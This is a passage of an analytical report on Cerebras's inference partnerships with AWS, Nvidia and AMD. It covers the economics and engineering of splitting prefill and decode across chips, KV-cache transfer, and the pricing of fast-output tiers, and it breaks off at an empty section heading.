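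AWS's example may have helped Cerebras win Microsoft and Oracle as partners. A cloud company considering the CS-3 has to decide whether it can cool the machine, secure it and connect it to an existing service, and AWS had publicly agreed to do all three. Competition could also have played a part, since a company that sells against Bedrock would not want AWS to be the only large cloud with Cerebras's wafers. The timing fits, because both deals became public after AWS signed its contract in June.

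But other explanations fit just as well, and some have more evidence behind them. OpenAI signed before AWS did, for a far larger amount. By August, Cerebras was running GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, at 750 tokens per second, and a prospective buyer could learn more from that than from AWS's plans. Cerebras also had $8.6 billion in cash and investments by the end of June, mostly from its stock-market listing, which should reassure buyers worried about relying on a young supplier.

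In November, Feldman told analysts that long waits for GPUs and their higher cost were creating an opening for Cerebras, especially in hardware sales. He has an interest in describing demand as strong, but his explanation would apply even without the AWS deal. Cognition's coding tools, for example, already ran on Cerebras before the AWS partnership, according to Asplund, and in 2026 the company signed for more capacity in Cerebras's own cloud.

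AMD and Nvidia had a separate reason to take part. Each sells the chips that process the prompt, so a Cerebras wafer can bring in GPU sales. AWS may have given them the idea of the split or shown that a large company wanted it, but they seem unlikely to have needed its approval. Growing demand for speed probably explains most of the new partnerships, with some help from AWS's example among the cloud companies.

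The new routes make AWS less important to Cerebras, but Cerebras still relies on partners, several of which are also competitors. Nvidia sells Groq chips for the stage of inference that Cerebras does best, so it could one day favor its own product, just as AWS could. Cerebras is still better off with several such partners than with one, as long as they don't all turn to their own chips at the same time.

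Cerebras sold shares at $185 in its May offering, and they closed at $311.07 on the first day of trading, as Wheatley reported in *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (2026). The shares fell in June after the company forecast a lower gross margin, and again in August when the backlog barely grew. On December 1 they rose 17 percent on news of the Nvidia partnership, to $116.77, still 37 percent below the offering price. Investors evidently cared more about the partnership than about the launch of Trainium3SR the same day, perhaps because they had never counted on much revenue from Bedrock.

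### Customers, machines and buildings

More distribution helps only if Cerebras has capacity to sell. In August it reported that it had more than 600 megawatts of data center capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. OpenAI's order, which runs through 2028, is for 750 megawatts. Even if Cerebras gave OpenAI all the capacity it had secured, it would need more to complete that contract, and it also has to serve Cognition, Lovable and its other cloud customers.

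Manufacturing looks like less of a constraint. Cerebras said it would increase capacity more than tenfold during 2026, with new lines at three contract manufacturers, and had secured the wafers it needed from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Its design also avoids HBM, TSMC's newest 3-nanometer process, and the advanced packaging that joins HBM to a processor, all of which are in short supply. Although these are the company's own assurances, and a tenfold increase is a lot to manage in one year, a company whose chips use HBM could not give most of them.

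Data centers are harder to obtain quickly, and Cerebras has to pay for many of them before they bring in much revenue. Its lease costs were $43 million in the first quarter, up from $12 million a year earlier, and it had signed another $2.3 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun. The cloud business's core gross margin fell from 53 percent in the first quarter to 42 percent in the second. Some of that drop probably came from sites that were not yet full, though a lower price for OpenAI could have had the same effect.

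The fall in hardware sales may have a similar cause. Between March and June, Cerebras's inventory of parts and finished machines fell from $89 million to $33 million, while the value of its property and equipment rose by $414 million. Cerebras appears to have installed many of the machines in its own data centers, where they bring in revenue over several years instead of all at once. Unsold machines evidently did not pile up, so weak hardware revenue is poor evidence that Cerebras lacks customers.

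Wheatley inferred from OpenAI's large share of the backlog that other customers don't have to wait as long for their orders. If that is right, Cerebras could sell more machines to companies that have their own buildings to house them, and distribution does limit its sales to those companies.

AWS supplies the building, electricity and cooling as well as the customers, so the deal eases the shortage that most restricts Cerebras's own cloud. This may be the strongest argument for the deal, though optimists usually leave it out. Cerebras doesn't have the space to serve a thousand new customers in its own cloud, but if they came through Bedrock, it would only need to supply the machines, and AWS would have to find somewhere to put them. The partnership with Nvidia can help in the same way where customers install the systems themselves.

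The CS-4 should help with both shortages. It runs the same wafer faster, so Cerebras could serve more users with each wafer it buys from TSMC and each cabinet it installs, although the faster clock presumably uses more electricity. 证券时报 reported in November that the system was close to mass production, and the plan with Nvidia includes it for 2027, along with a later generation, the CS-5.

Cerebras wrote off $2.3 million of inventory in the first quarter, mainly because of the move to a new generation of machines, and some buyers may hold back orders until the new machine arrives. AWS has particular reason to wait, because its March plan was for CS-3 systems and a faster model may be on sale by the time the joint service opens. A delay by AWS could postpone the large order Cerebras hopes for, even if Bedrock's customers like the service.

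## Does splitting the work between two chips deliver the promised gain?

In March, Cerebras promised AWS five times as much fast-token capacity from the same hardware footprint once Trainium took over prefill. By December it had measured a fivefold gain per megawatt in its own cloud, but with AMD GPUs instead of Trainium processing the prompts. Neither Cerebras nor AWS had published a result for the system AWS was building. Splitting the work can multiply a wafer's output when prompts are long and answers are short, but it gains almost nothing when answers are long. In both cases the operator has to pay for the second set of chips.

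### The path of a request

Suppose a customer sends a 20,000-token prompt to a model with 70 billion parameters. Routing software picks a group of Trainium chips that can start soon and a group of wafers with room for another conversation. Each group needs a complete copy of the model, so the joint system stores the weights twice. The Trainium chips process the prompt, build the KV cache and produce the first token. The system copies the cache over EFA into the wafers' memory, and the wafers generate the rest of the answer.

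Talpade calls Cerebras's copying software KV Portal. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets network cards move data between two machines' memory without involving either machine's main processor.

The cache is large. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value for each of its key-value heads, the parts of the layer that keep a record of earlier text. Llama 70B has 80 layers with 8 such heads, each head holds 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

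2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

The cache for the 20,000-token prompt is therefore 6.6 GB, which takes 0.13 seconds to send at 400 gigabits per second. At 2,100 tokens per second, the wafers take 0.48 seconds to generate a 1,000-token answer, so waiting for the whole transfer would add more than a quarter to that time.

The system can hide most of the transfer delay by sending the cache layer by layer. Trainium can send each layer's keys and values while it works on the next layer. A single Trainium3 would need at least 1.1 seconds to process this prompt, so nearly all of the cache could arrive before prefill ends, leaving only the last layer's share, which takes less than 2 milliseconds to send. But AWS will want to spread long prompts over many chips to shorten the wait for the first token. Nine chips at peak speed would finish prefill in about the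 time one 400-gigabit link needs to carry the cache. Beyond that point, adding chips would shorten the wait further only if AWS also added links.

In the program for QCon, a conference for software engineers, Nancy Zheng, who leads inference engineering at Cerebras, described the interconnect as quickly becoming the most critical part of such a system. The other engineering problems she listed include balancing the two groups of machines and handling a failure without interrupting answers in progress. Each request depends on both groups and the network between them, while a request on an ordinary system depends on only one group.

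### How caches crowd the wafers

The wafers must hold the whole cache until they finish the answer, so moving prefill to Trainium does not solve their memory shortage. After storing Llama 70B's weights, two wafers have 18 GB left, enough for only two conversations of 20,000 tokens. A single conversation of 128,000 tokens would need 42 GB, nearly all the memory on one wafer.

Larger models need many more wafers. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses the example of Kimi K3, an open model with 3 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, each of its 93 layers takes up about 16 GB. In 69 layers, the model keeps a small, fixed-size summary of the conversation, so two of these layers fit on a wafer. The other 24 store keys and values for every token, so each gets its own wafer, with 28 GB left for caches. The model needs 59 wafers in total. Cerebras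 keeps them busy by passing many requests through at once, each at a different stage, but the cache space on the 24 single-layer wafers limits how many requests it can accept.

*Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and prompts of up to a million tokens, would need a minimum of about 20 systems. Serving 256 requests at once would take about 40, roughly half of them to store conversations rather than the model.

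Newer model designs ease the problem by shrinking the cache. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured the caches of an internal Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. Three of every four layers in that model use the kind of summary found in Kimi K3. A 128,000-token prompt produced 2.4 GB of cache, about a seventeenth of what Llama 70B needs, although the Moonshot model is 14 times as large.

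Smaller caches also reduce network traffic. The same researchers found that a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, processing a 32,000-token prompt, produced cache at 60 gigabits per second with MiniMax-M2.5, which stores keys and values in every layer. It produced less than 5 gigabits per second with MiMo-V2-Flash, a larger model in which most layers use only recent tokens. AWS's choice of models could therefore affect the joint system as much as the speed of EFA does.

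### Where a factor of five comes from

When wafers handle both stages, decode takes up some share of their time, d. If other chips take over prefill, the wafers can spend all their time on decode, and their output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ d. The prefill chips also use electricity. If they add a fraction g to the power the wafers draw, the result is:

gain per megawatt = 1 ÷ (d × (1 + g))

If g = 0, a fivefold gain means d was 0.2, so prefill had been using 80 percent of the wafers' time. The formula also works for floor space or money if g stands for the extra space or cost.

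A share of 80 percent is plausible for coding agents. The typical AgentX request has about 7,100 new input tokens and 444 output tokens. Cerebras has not published how much wafer time each kind of token takes, so the table's figures are based on the assumption that one output token takes as much wafer time as four input tokens. With that assumption, the coding agent gets exactly the promised gain.

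| Request | New input tokens | Output tokens | Decode's share, d | Gain with g = 0 | Gain with g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step by a coding agent | 7,100 | 444 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Long report on a document | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Short question, long answer | 900 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In the last case there is almost no gain, even if the prefill chips use no power. If they increase power use by a quarter, the split system produces 11 percent less output per megawatt than wafers alone. Such requests are common because reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. This explains why Cerebras told customers in March that the ordinary arrangement was "still ideal" for a mix of workloads.

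The fraction g also has to grow with the gain, because the prefill chips must keep up with the wafers. If prefill took 80 percent of a wafer's time and moving it to other chips raises output fivefold, each wafer needs enough prefill chips to match four wafers doing only prefill. In peak compute, about six Trainium3 chips equal one wafer, so AWS would need around 25 per wafer.

At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.05 per chip-hour, those 25 Trainium chips cost $26 an hour. A $1 million Cerebras system, spread over five years, costs $23 an hour before electricity. Adding the Trainium chips would more than double the cost, so a fivefold gain in output would be only about a 2.3-fold gain per dollar. This rough estimate assumes both chips run equally close to their peak speed. If wafers are less efficient at prefill than Trainium, AWS needs fewer Trainium chips and the gain per dollar is higher.

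Memory could reduce the gain further. The formula assumes that the wafers can use the time freed from prefill to serve more conversations, but they may not have enough memory to hold them. Long prompts have the most prefill to move off the wafers, but they also produce the largest caches. For a model like Llama 70B, the requests that should benefit most from the split may fill the wafers' memory while the wafers still have idle time.

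### The measurement of November 14

On November 14, Cerebras began splitting the work for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, between two chips in its public cloud. AMD Instinct GPUs took over processing the prompts, and CS-3 systems continued to generate the answers. Talpade reports that throughput per megawatt rose to five times its previous level with no loss of output speed. The published graph covers a little over four hours.

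Cerebras's November result is much better evidence than the earlier announcements of a fivefold gain, because it came from customers' requests on working machines. The March figure was a forecast. In July, AMD (2026) advertised "up to 5x" more tokens per second per watt, but according to a footnote, AMD and Cerebras had modeled that figure for a Kimi model with a trillion parameters.

The result also implies that wafers are poor at prefill. If wafers draw about the same power in both stages, a fivefold gain per megawatt is possible only if the GPUs process prompts with less than a fifth of the energy the wafers needed. Otherwise the GPUs' power use would cancel too much of the gain, even if prefill had taken nearly all of the wafers' time. This strengthens the case for almost any efficient prefill chip, including Trainium.

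Talpade does not give the length of the prompts, the number of machines or the time to first token. The time to first token matters because users could wait longer for an answer to start even if the output speed is unchanged. Traffic could also have affected the result, because throughput on a shared service depends on how many requests customers send. If the machines had been partly idle before, a busier afternoon would raise throughput per megawatt. Running the same requests at full load before and after the change would rule out an effect from traffic.

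The choice of model also made the transfer easier. Half of the 36 layers in GPT-OSS-120B attend to only the last 128 tokens, and the cache grows by about 0.04 MB per token, a ninth as much as for Llama 70B. A network fast enough for this model could still slow down a model with larger caches.

For AWS, the untested parts are Trainium and EFA. AMD's GPUs can run the open-source prefill programs that Cerebras supports, but AWS uses its own software for Trainium and must convert the cache into a form the wafers can use. The CS-3's network card outputs standard Ethernet, so AWS may need an extra step to connect it to EFA. Xie and colleagues think Cerebras designed the CS-4's replaceable network module so that AWS could fit its own EFA cards. If so, the CS-4 may suit the joint system better than the CS-3 that AWS agreed to install.

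The Nvidia partnership doesn't fill this gap in the evidence. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) notes that the companies announced the partnership without an equivalent measurement for Nvidia's GB300 racks.

### What researchers found with other pairs of chips

Two research systems from 2024, Splitwise and DistServe, showed the benefits of separating prefill and decode on GPUs. Large services have since widely adopted the method, and researchers have begun to combine different kinds of chips.

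The closest match to the AWS design uses a Groq system, which also keeps the model in SRAM. Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026), in *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, ran Llama 2 7B on an Nvidia A100 GPU and on a rack of 72 Groq cards. For a 1,600-token prompt, the GPU finished prefill in 0.1 seconds and the Groq rack in 4.1. The Groq rack then wrote a token every 3 milliseconds, while the GPU took at least 12. (The gap in prefill is partly due to software, because the Groq program read the prompt one token at a time.)

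The researchers estimated the pair's performance without connecting the two machines, by adding the measured times to an estimate for sending the cache. They found that the pair beat the GPU alone unless the prompt was far longer than the answer. The limit was a prompt about 50 times as long as the answer on a 25-gigabit network, and nearly 200 times as long at 100 gigabits. The basic idea therefore works for a single user even on a fairly slow network. But the Groq program could serve only one request at a time, and with more than four requests at once, the GPU alone produced more tokens in total. The researchers did not consider cost.

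Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HBM Is Not All You Need*, built a working system in which four cheap Tenstorrent chips handled prefill and an Nvidia A100 handled decode, connected by a 100-gigabit network. They compared it with two A100s that split the work the same way, and measured how many requests per second each system could serve while answering at least 90 percent of them on time. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the mixed system served 3.2 times as many requests per second as the two A100s, and 4.8 times as many per dollar. With a 4-billion-parameter model and short prompts, it served only about half as many as the two A100s, because one A100 could process those prompts faster than all four Tenstorrent chips.

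Their hardest problem, which AWS also faces, was that the two chips used different cache formats. The Tenstorrent chips stored the cache as 8-bit numbers in square tiles, while the A100 needed 16-bit numbers in rows. Converting the cache before sending it would have doubled the network traffic, so the team sent the original bytes and had the A100 convert them as it used them. The conversion program took 1.5 milliseconds per request instead of 72. AWS will need something similar for Trainium and the wafer, though Cerebras's software may do part of the conversion.

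*Prefill-as-a-Service* found smaller gains from pairing more similar chips. Moonshot's researchers measured a trillion-parameter model on two Nvidia GPUs, the fast H200 and the slower H20, and used the results to estimate how a combined cluster would perform. The estimated throughput of 32 H200s and 64 H20s was 54 percent higher than that of 96 H20s. But H200s cost more, and for the same money the estimated gain was only about 15 percent.

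Throughput depended heavily on how the cluster divided the requests. When the H200s did all the prefill and the H20s all the decode, throughput rose by just 16 percent. The H20s could complete 6.25 requests per second, but the H200s supplied only 2.45, leaving more than 60 percent of the decode capacity idle. The better version sent only prompts with more than about 19,400 new tokens to the H200s and processed the rest on the H20s. AWS could do the same by sending long prompts through Trainium and short ones directly to the wafers, since it plans to support both arrangements.

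Chips designed from scratch for each stage have also shown moderate gains, though only in simulation. *SPAD* (2025) modeled a prefill chip with cheaper memory and a decode chip with less computing capacity. A simulated cluster of the two matched the performance of a cluster of H100 GPUs, while its hardware cost 19 to 41 percent less and drew 2 to 17 percent less power.

The gains range from 15 percent to almost fivefold largely because each study compared its system with something different. Wei and colleagues replaced a GPU with chips that each cost a twelfth as much, while Moonshot's researchers paired two GPUs that can each do either job reasonably well. Cerebras compared its split system with wafers working alone, which are expensive and apparently bad at prefill, so a large gain is not surprising. The joint system wouldn't necessarily beat Trainium alone by a similar factor. For customers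 who don't need the highest speed, Trainium alone may still cost less per token.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the split on a single server and found it slower for both long and short prompts. When one set of chips did everything, long prompts did delay other users' answers, but moving the cache took longer than the separation saved. The study concludes that the method needs several servers and a fast dedicated network, which AWS has. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that larger ones gained more from the split.

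### Why agents complicate the split

Reusing the KV cache from a coding agent's previous step saves most of the prefill, but the wafers still need the full cache to generate the next part of the answer. They can either keep it while the agent runs its command, which takes up memory another user could have used, or receive it again afterward.

Whether the system sends the whole cache or only the new part can determine whether the split saves any time. On the median AgentX request, with 142,000 tokens of input, a wafer writing 2,000 tokens per second would finish its output about one second sooner than Trainium3 at 350. If the cache were as large as Llama 70B's, sending it for all 142,000 tokens at 400 gigabits per second would take 0.93 seconds and cancel nearly all of that saving. Sending only the cache for the 7,100 new tokens would take 0.05 seconds. These speeds come from different models,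 and newer models have smaller caches, but the example shows why AWS has to decide carefully where to keep each conversation's cache between steps.

*Not All Prefills Are Equal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem on Nvidia H100 GPUs. In a standard split system, data flows only from the prefill machines to the decode machines. The prefill machines never receive the keys and values for the model's answer, so they have to process that answer again in the next turn. Letting the decode machines handle short follow-up messages themselves cut the wait for the first token of later answers by about 68 percent.

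This worked because short additions to a stored conversation barely slow output for other users. On one GPU serving 200 conversations, processing a new 1,024-token prompt slowed everyone's output by 48 percent, while adding 1,024 tokens to an existing conversation slowed it by 2 percent. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) similarly proposes that decode machines take on some prefill when they have spare capacity.

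Wafers could also do this, since they can run both prefill and decode. AWS would avoid some transfers but lose some of the promised capacity, because the time wafers spend on prefill is not available for decode. Trainium would still be the better choice for long tool results, such as the contents of a large file.

Xie and colleagues argue that the fixed ratio of prefill to decode hardware is also a longer-term risk, because demand has already shifted in both directions. Reasoning models needed more decode because their answers were longer, and then coding agents reused so much of their prompts that they needed less prefill computation. A single ratio is unlikely to stay right for the five or more years the machines are in service.

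AWS is less exposed to this risk than a company that buys chips only for prefill. Trainium3 can run both stages, so AWS could move idle chips to its ordinary Bedrock service. Idle wafers would be harder to reuse because they are too expensive for customers who don't need the speed. AWS would therefore probably do better to install too many Trainium chips than too few.

### Other ways to divide the work

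Cerebras ranks splitting prefill from decode as the fastest of the three methods it compares. Talpade's chart has no numbers, but the amount of communication each method needs supports the ranking.

| Division | What crosses the network | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill and decode | The KV cache | Once per request |
| Draft and target model | A few guessed tokens and the corrections | Once per round of guesses |
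| Attention and feed-forward layers | Intermediate results | Twice per layer for every token |

The second method is speculative decoding, with a small model guessing tokens on one machine and a large model checking them on another. *Callo* (2026) explains that checking preserves the large model's way of choosing tokens, so bad guesses slow the answer down but don't make it worse. The two machines exchange very little data, but the large model still has to read its weights from HBM in every round. If one Trainium3 reads the weights 70 times per second and keeps three tokens per round, the user gets at most 210 tokens per second. A wafer that holds the large model itself is much faster.

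The third method divides each layer of the model into an attention part, which reads the KV cache, and a feed-forward part, which contains most of the weights. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that decode alternates between the cache and the weights. An operator can keep the caches in the larger HBM of one chip and the feed-forward weights in the faster SRAM of another. According to Xie and colleagues, Nvidia promotes its Groq chips for this kind of split, and Cerebras also claims to support it.

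This would free the wafer memory that the caches take up, which the joint system with Trainium does not do. But every token has to cross the network twice per layer, or 160 times for Llama 70B. Xie and colleagues put the delay through Cerebras's network at 5 microseconds per crossing for the CS-3 and 3 for the CS-4, so the crossings alone would limit one user to 1,250 tokens per second on the CS-3 and about 2,100 on the CS-4. Arithmetic and memory reads would lower both figures. A model like Kimi K3 would lose less speed, because an operator could move only the attention parts of the 24 layers whose caches grow, which takes 48 crossings.

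Researchers are also trying to eliminate the transfer. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) proposes connecting two kinds of processor to the same memory, so the decode processor can read the cache where the prefill processor wrote it. AWS cannot do this with Trainium and a wafer because each has its own memory. For very long conversations, its most practical alternative is probably to divide the model's layers between Trainium and the CS-4, if the new network module can move data between them fast enough.

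## Will customers pay more for faster answers?

Extra capacity for fast tokens is worth building only if enough customers will pay more for speed. AWS and Cerebras both expected that demand to come from coding agents and interactive products. An agent calls the model many times to finish one task, and each call usually depends on the previous result, so a delay that hardly matters in a single chat answer can add up to several minutes.

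### How much sooner the task is finished

In March, Cerebras told customers, without naming a source, that coding agents generate about 15 times as many tokens per query as chat does. Anthropic had published the same multiple in 2025, but for groups of agents working together on research. It reported about four times for a single agent. If Cerebras used Anthropic's figure, it applied it too broadly. The figure is still plausible for a long coding task. An agent that writes 444 output tokens per request, the median in the AgentX test, would need 34 requests to write 15 times as much as a 1,000-token chat answer.

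Suppose an agent makes 40 calls, writes 1,000 tokens in each, and spends 3 seconds after each one running a tool, such as a search through the code. The whole task takes:

40 × (1,000 ÷ output speed + 3) seconds

At 100 tokens per second, the model generates text for 400 seconds and the tools run for 120, so the task takes 520 seconds. At 2,000 tokens per second, generation takes 20 seconds, but the tools still take 120, so the task takes 140 seconds. Generation is 20 times faster, but the whole task is only 3.7 times faster. Even instant generation could not make this task more than 4.3 times faster.

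| Output speed (tokens per second) | Time for the task | Saved compared with the row above | Speedup for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 520 seconds | — | 1.0 |
| 250 | 280 seconds | 240 seconds | 1.9 |
| 400 | 220 seconds | 60 seconds | 2.4 |
| 800 | 170 seconds | 50 seconds | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 140 seconds | 30 seconds | 3.7 |

Most of the time saved comes from the first increases in speed, which is awkward for any seller of very fast hardware, including AWS. The Turbo version at its peak speed would save the agent only 82 seconds more than standard Ergo at 400 tokens per second.

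The example also leaves out the wait for each answer to start. Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many models, lists this delay as 1.1 seconds on its page for the OpenAI model, *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*. Forty such delays add 44 seconds at either speed, which cuts the speedup at 2,000 tokens per second from 3.7 times to 3.1 times.

Cerebras tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the office tasks in a test called GDPval. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that the model finished them 5.6 times faster on Cerebras hardware than on OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI says the model generates output up to 14 times faster. If the tasks got the full 14-fold speedup, about 12 percent of the original time went to something other than generating text, compared with 23 percent in the example above. So these tasks probably relied less on slow tools than the imaginary agent does.

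Er also compares how long two models took to answer the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a PhD-level test. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes on Cerebras, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. Cerebras says Sol's output speed was 11 times that of Fable 5. This comparison is less useful because the two models may write different amounts of text to reach an answer.

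### Who gains most and least

The time that tool calls take matters as much as the number of tokens. If each tool call in the example took half a second, raising the output speed from 100 to 2,000 tokens per second would make the task more than ten times faster. If each call took 30 seconds, as a large set of software tests might, the total time would fall only from 1,600 seconds to 1,220.

Voice products gain a lot from faster models because callers spend less time in silence while the model reasons or looks something up. A thousand tokens of reasoning take 10 seconds at 100 tokens per second, long enough for a caller to wonder whether the line has gone dead, but only half a second at 2,000. The speech itself doesn't require a faster model, since people speak at around three or four tokens per second, which any of these services can exceed.

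Live coding also benefits from faster answers because the programmer is watching the screen and can't decide on the next step until the model finishes. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a guide for users of its Claude Code programming tool, recommends the faster setting for debugging, quick rounds of changes and tight deadlines, and the standard setting for long unattended tasks and automated testing.

Overnight batches gain almost nothing from faster answers, since nobody cares whether they finish at three or five in the morning. Anthropic doesn't offer fast mode for batches. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, eligible background requests cost 30 percent less than standard if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40 percent less if the customer can wait up to eight. Batch processing costs half the standard price. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra,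 OpenAI's best public model, can cost $20 in a batch or $120 on OpenAI's fastest service.

### What the sellers charge

Anthropic set the early benchmark for the price of speed in February 2026, when it launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that cost six times the standard rate for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the price to twice the standard rate, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. In July, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also listed a price of twice the standard rate, for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's Ultrafast service, which began as a preview on Cerebras hardware, is a tier above its fast mode.

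| Model | Date of price | Standard price per million tokens (input / output) | Faster tier (input / output) | Price multiple | Advertised gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $5 / $25 | Fast: $30 / $150 | 6 | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | At launch, 2026 | $5 / $25 | Fast: $10 / $50 | 2 | 2.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $5 / $30 | Fast: $10 / $60 | 2 | Up to 2.5 times |
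| GPT-6.1 Sol | November 2026 | $2 / $10 | Ultrafast: $12 / $60 | 6 | Up to 8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | $10 / $50 | Ultrafast: $60 / $300 | 6 | Up to 8 times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 / $40 | Fast: $16 / $80 | 2 | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Until February 28, 2027 | $8 / $40 | Ultrafast: $24 / $120 | 3 | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | From March 1, 2027 | $8 / $40 | Ultrafast: $48 / $240 | 6 | — |
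| Ergo, on Bedrock | December 2026 | $1 / $3 | Turbo: not yet announced | — | About 5.5 times |

Customers paying six times the standard price got 2.5 times the speed in February and up to eight times by October. Speed has also become cheaper in dollar terms. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the same in October for GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, on the much faster Ultrafast service.

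In November, Anthropic charged $8 and $40 for fast mode on Opus 5.5, and $16 and $80 on Fable 5.2. Claude's fast mode isn't available on Bedrock or on Claude Platform on AWS, the other AWS route that Anthropic lists, so Bedrock customers who want faster answers from Claude have to buy them elsewhere.

### The price of an hour saved

Whether these premiums are reasonable depends on how much the waiting costs. If the 40-call session runs on GPT-6.1 Sol, and each call has the input of the median AgentX request, it sends about 142,000 tokens per call. With 95 percent of them cached, OpenAI bills about 134,900 tokens per call at $0.10 per million, its rate for cached input. It bills the other 7,100 at $2.50 per million, its rate for new input that it stores for the next call. With output at $10 per million, the session costs $1.65.

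The table assumes a standard speed of 100 tokens per second and the largest advertised gains. It also assumes that Fast mode speeds up GPT-6.1 Sol as much as it did GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Tier | Output speed (tokens per second) | Session time | Session cost | Price of each hour saved, compared with the tier above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 520 seconds | $1.65 | — |
| Fast | 250 | 280 seconds | $3.30 | $25 |
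| Ultrafast | 800 | 170 seconds | $9.90 | $216 |

At $25 per hour saved, Fast mode is a bargain for a company whose programmers would otherwise be waiting. The step up to Ultrafast costs $216 per hour saved, which few employers would pay for an ordinary programmer's time, though it might suit a trading firm or an online shop whose checkout has stopped working.

GPT-6.2 Sol has the same standard prices as GPT-6.1 Sol, but until the end of February OpenAI is charging three times the standard rate for the Ultrafast version instead of six. If it is as fast as its predecessor, moving from Fast to Ultrafast costs about $54 per hour saved, which many more companies could justify than the $216 it will cost from March. OpenAI may be using the discount to get customers used to Ultrafast, or it may have found that too few wanted the service at six times the standard rate.

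Input accounts for three quarters of the session's cost, and OpenAI applies the premium to it as well, although it advertises faster generation. In AWS's joint system with Cerebras, Trainium processes the prompt, just as it does in the ordinary service, so AWS could charge the ordinary rate for input and a premium only for output. If output cost six times the standard price and input stayed the same, the session would cost $3.65. At the same 800 tokens per second, each hour saved compared with the standard tier would cost about $21. AWS would probably want to charge more for long conversations, because their KV caches take up scarce memory on the wafers.

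Customers can't easily buy speed only for the moments when someone is waiting. Anthropic's fast and standard modes use separate caches, so a user who turns on fast mode mid-session pays the full fast-mode price for all the text so far. On Opus 5.5, that comes to $1.14 for a 142,000-token conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to turn on fast mode at the start of a session.

### Ultrafast, on Cerebras and then on Nvidia

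OpenAI introduced Ultrafast mode on August 13, 2026, in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026). It ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, or 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Until then, customers who wanted such speeds had to use a smaller or more specialized model.

Only selected business customers could use the preview, through OpenAI's API. OpenAI announced no price and said it would expand access as capacity grew. The first customers worked in areas such as coding, commerce, financial research and customer support. Inside OpenAI, engineers used the service during outages to read logs and prepare repairs. Its researchers, who usually ran a batch of experiments overnight, expected to fit several rounds into one working day.

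OpenAI released Ultrafast more widely on October 1, with the newer GPT-6 Astra. It was available through the API and to some users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office work and programming. This release ran on different hardware, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and was up to eight times as fast as the standard version, according to a post on Nvidia's blog, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). OpenAI's staff credited part of the gain to the company's own models, which had helped improve the software that runs on the GPUs.

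GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later. OpenAI offered it through the API and to Pro 500 subscribers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026), a Chinese news report. It was also available on some business and education plans that pay by usage, once an administrator switched it on. Customers could keep their data in the United States or the European Union.

Cerebras shares fell 20 percent in a week after OpenAI chose Nvidia's GPUs for a model, as 杨 reported in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*. The model was GPT-6.1 Sol according to that article, which relays a CNBC report, but GPT-6 Astra according to Nvidia's own post. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in response that Cerebras remained a close partner in work on speed, and the shares recovered part of the loss. Analysts at Citi left their revenue forecasts for Cerebras unchanged. They expected the leading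 AI companies to launch new models on their internal chips first and move them to Cerebras or other outside hardware later.

Ultrafast on a GPU, at eight times the standard speed, may be well short of 750 tokens per second. Vercel lists GPT-6 Astra at 84 tokens per second in Fast mode. If Fast mode makes Astra 2.5 times faster, as OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard speed is about 34 tokens per second and Ultrafast would reach about 270. An agent in the example session would need 268 seconds at 270 tokens per second and 173 seconds at 750. Cerebras would keep a real advantage, but OpenAI evidently thought the GPU version was fast enough to sell at six times the standard price.

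### Evidence that customers want it

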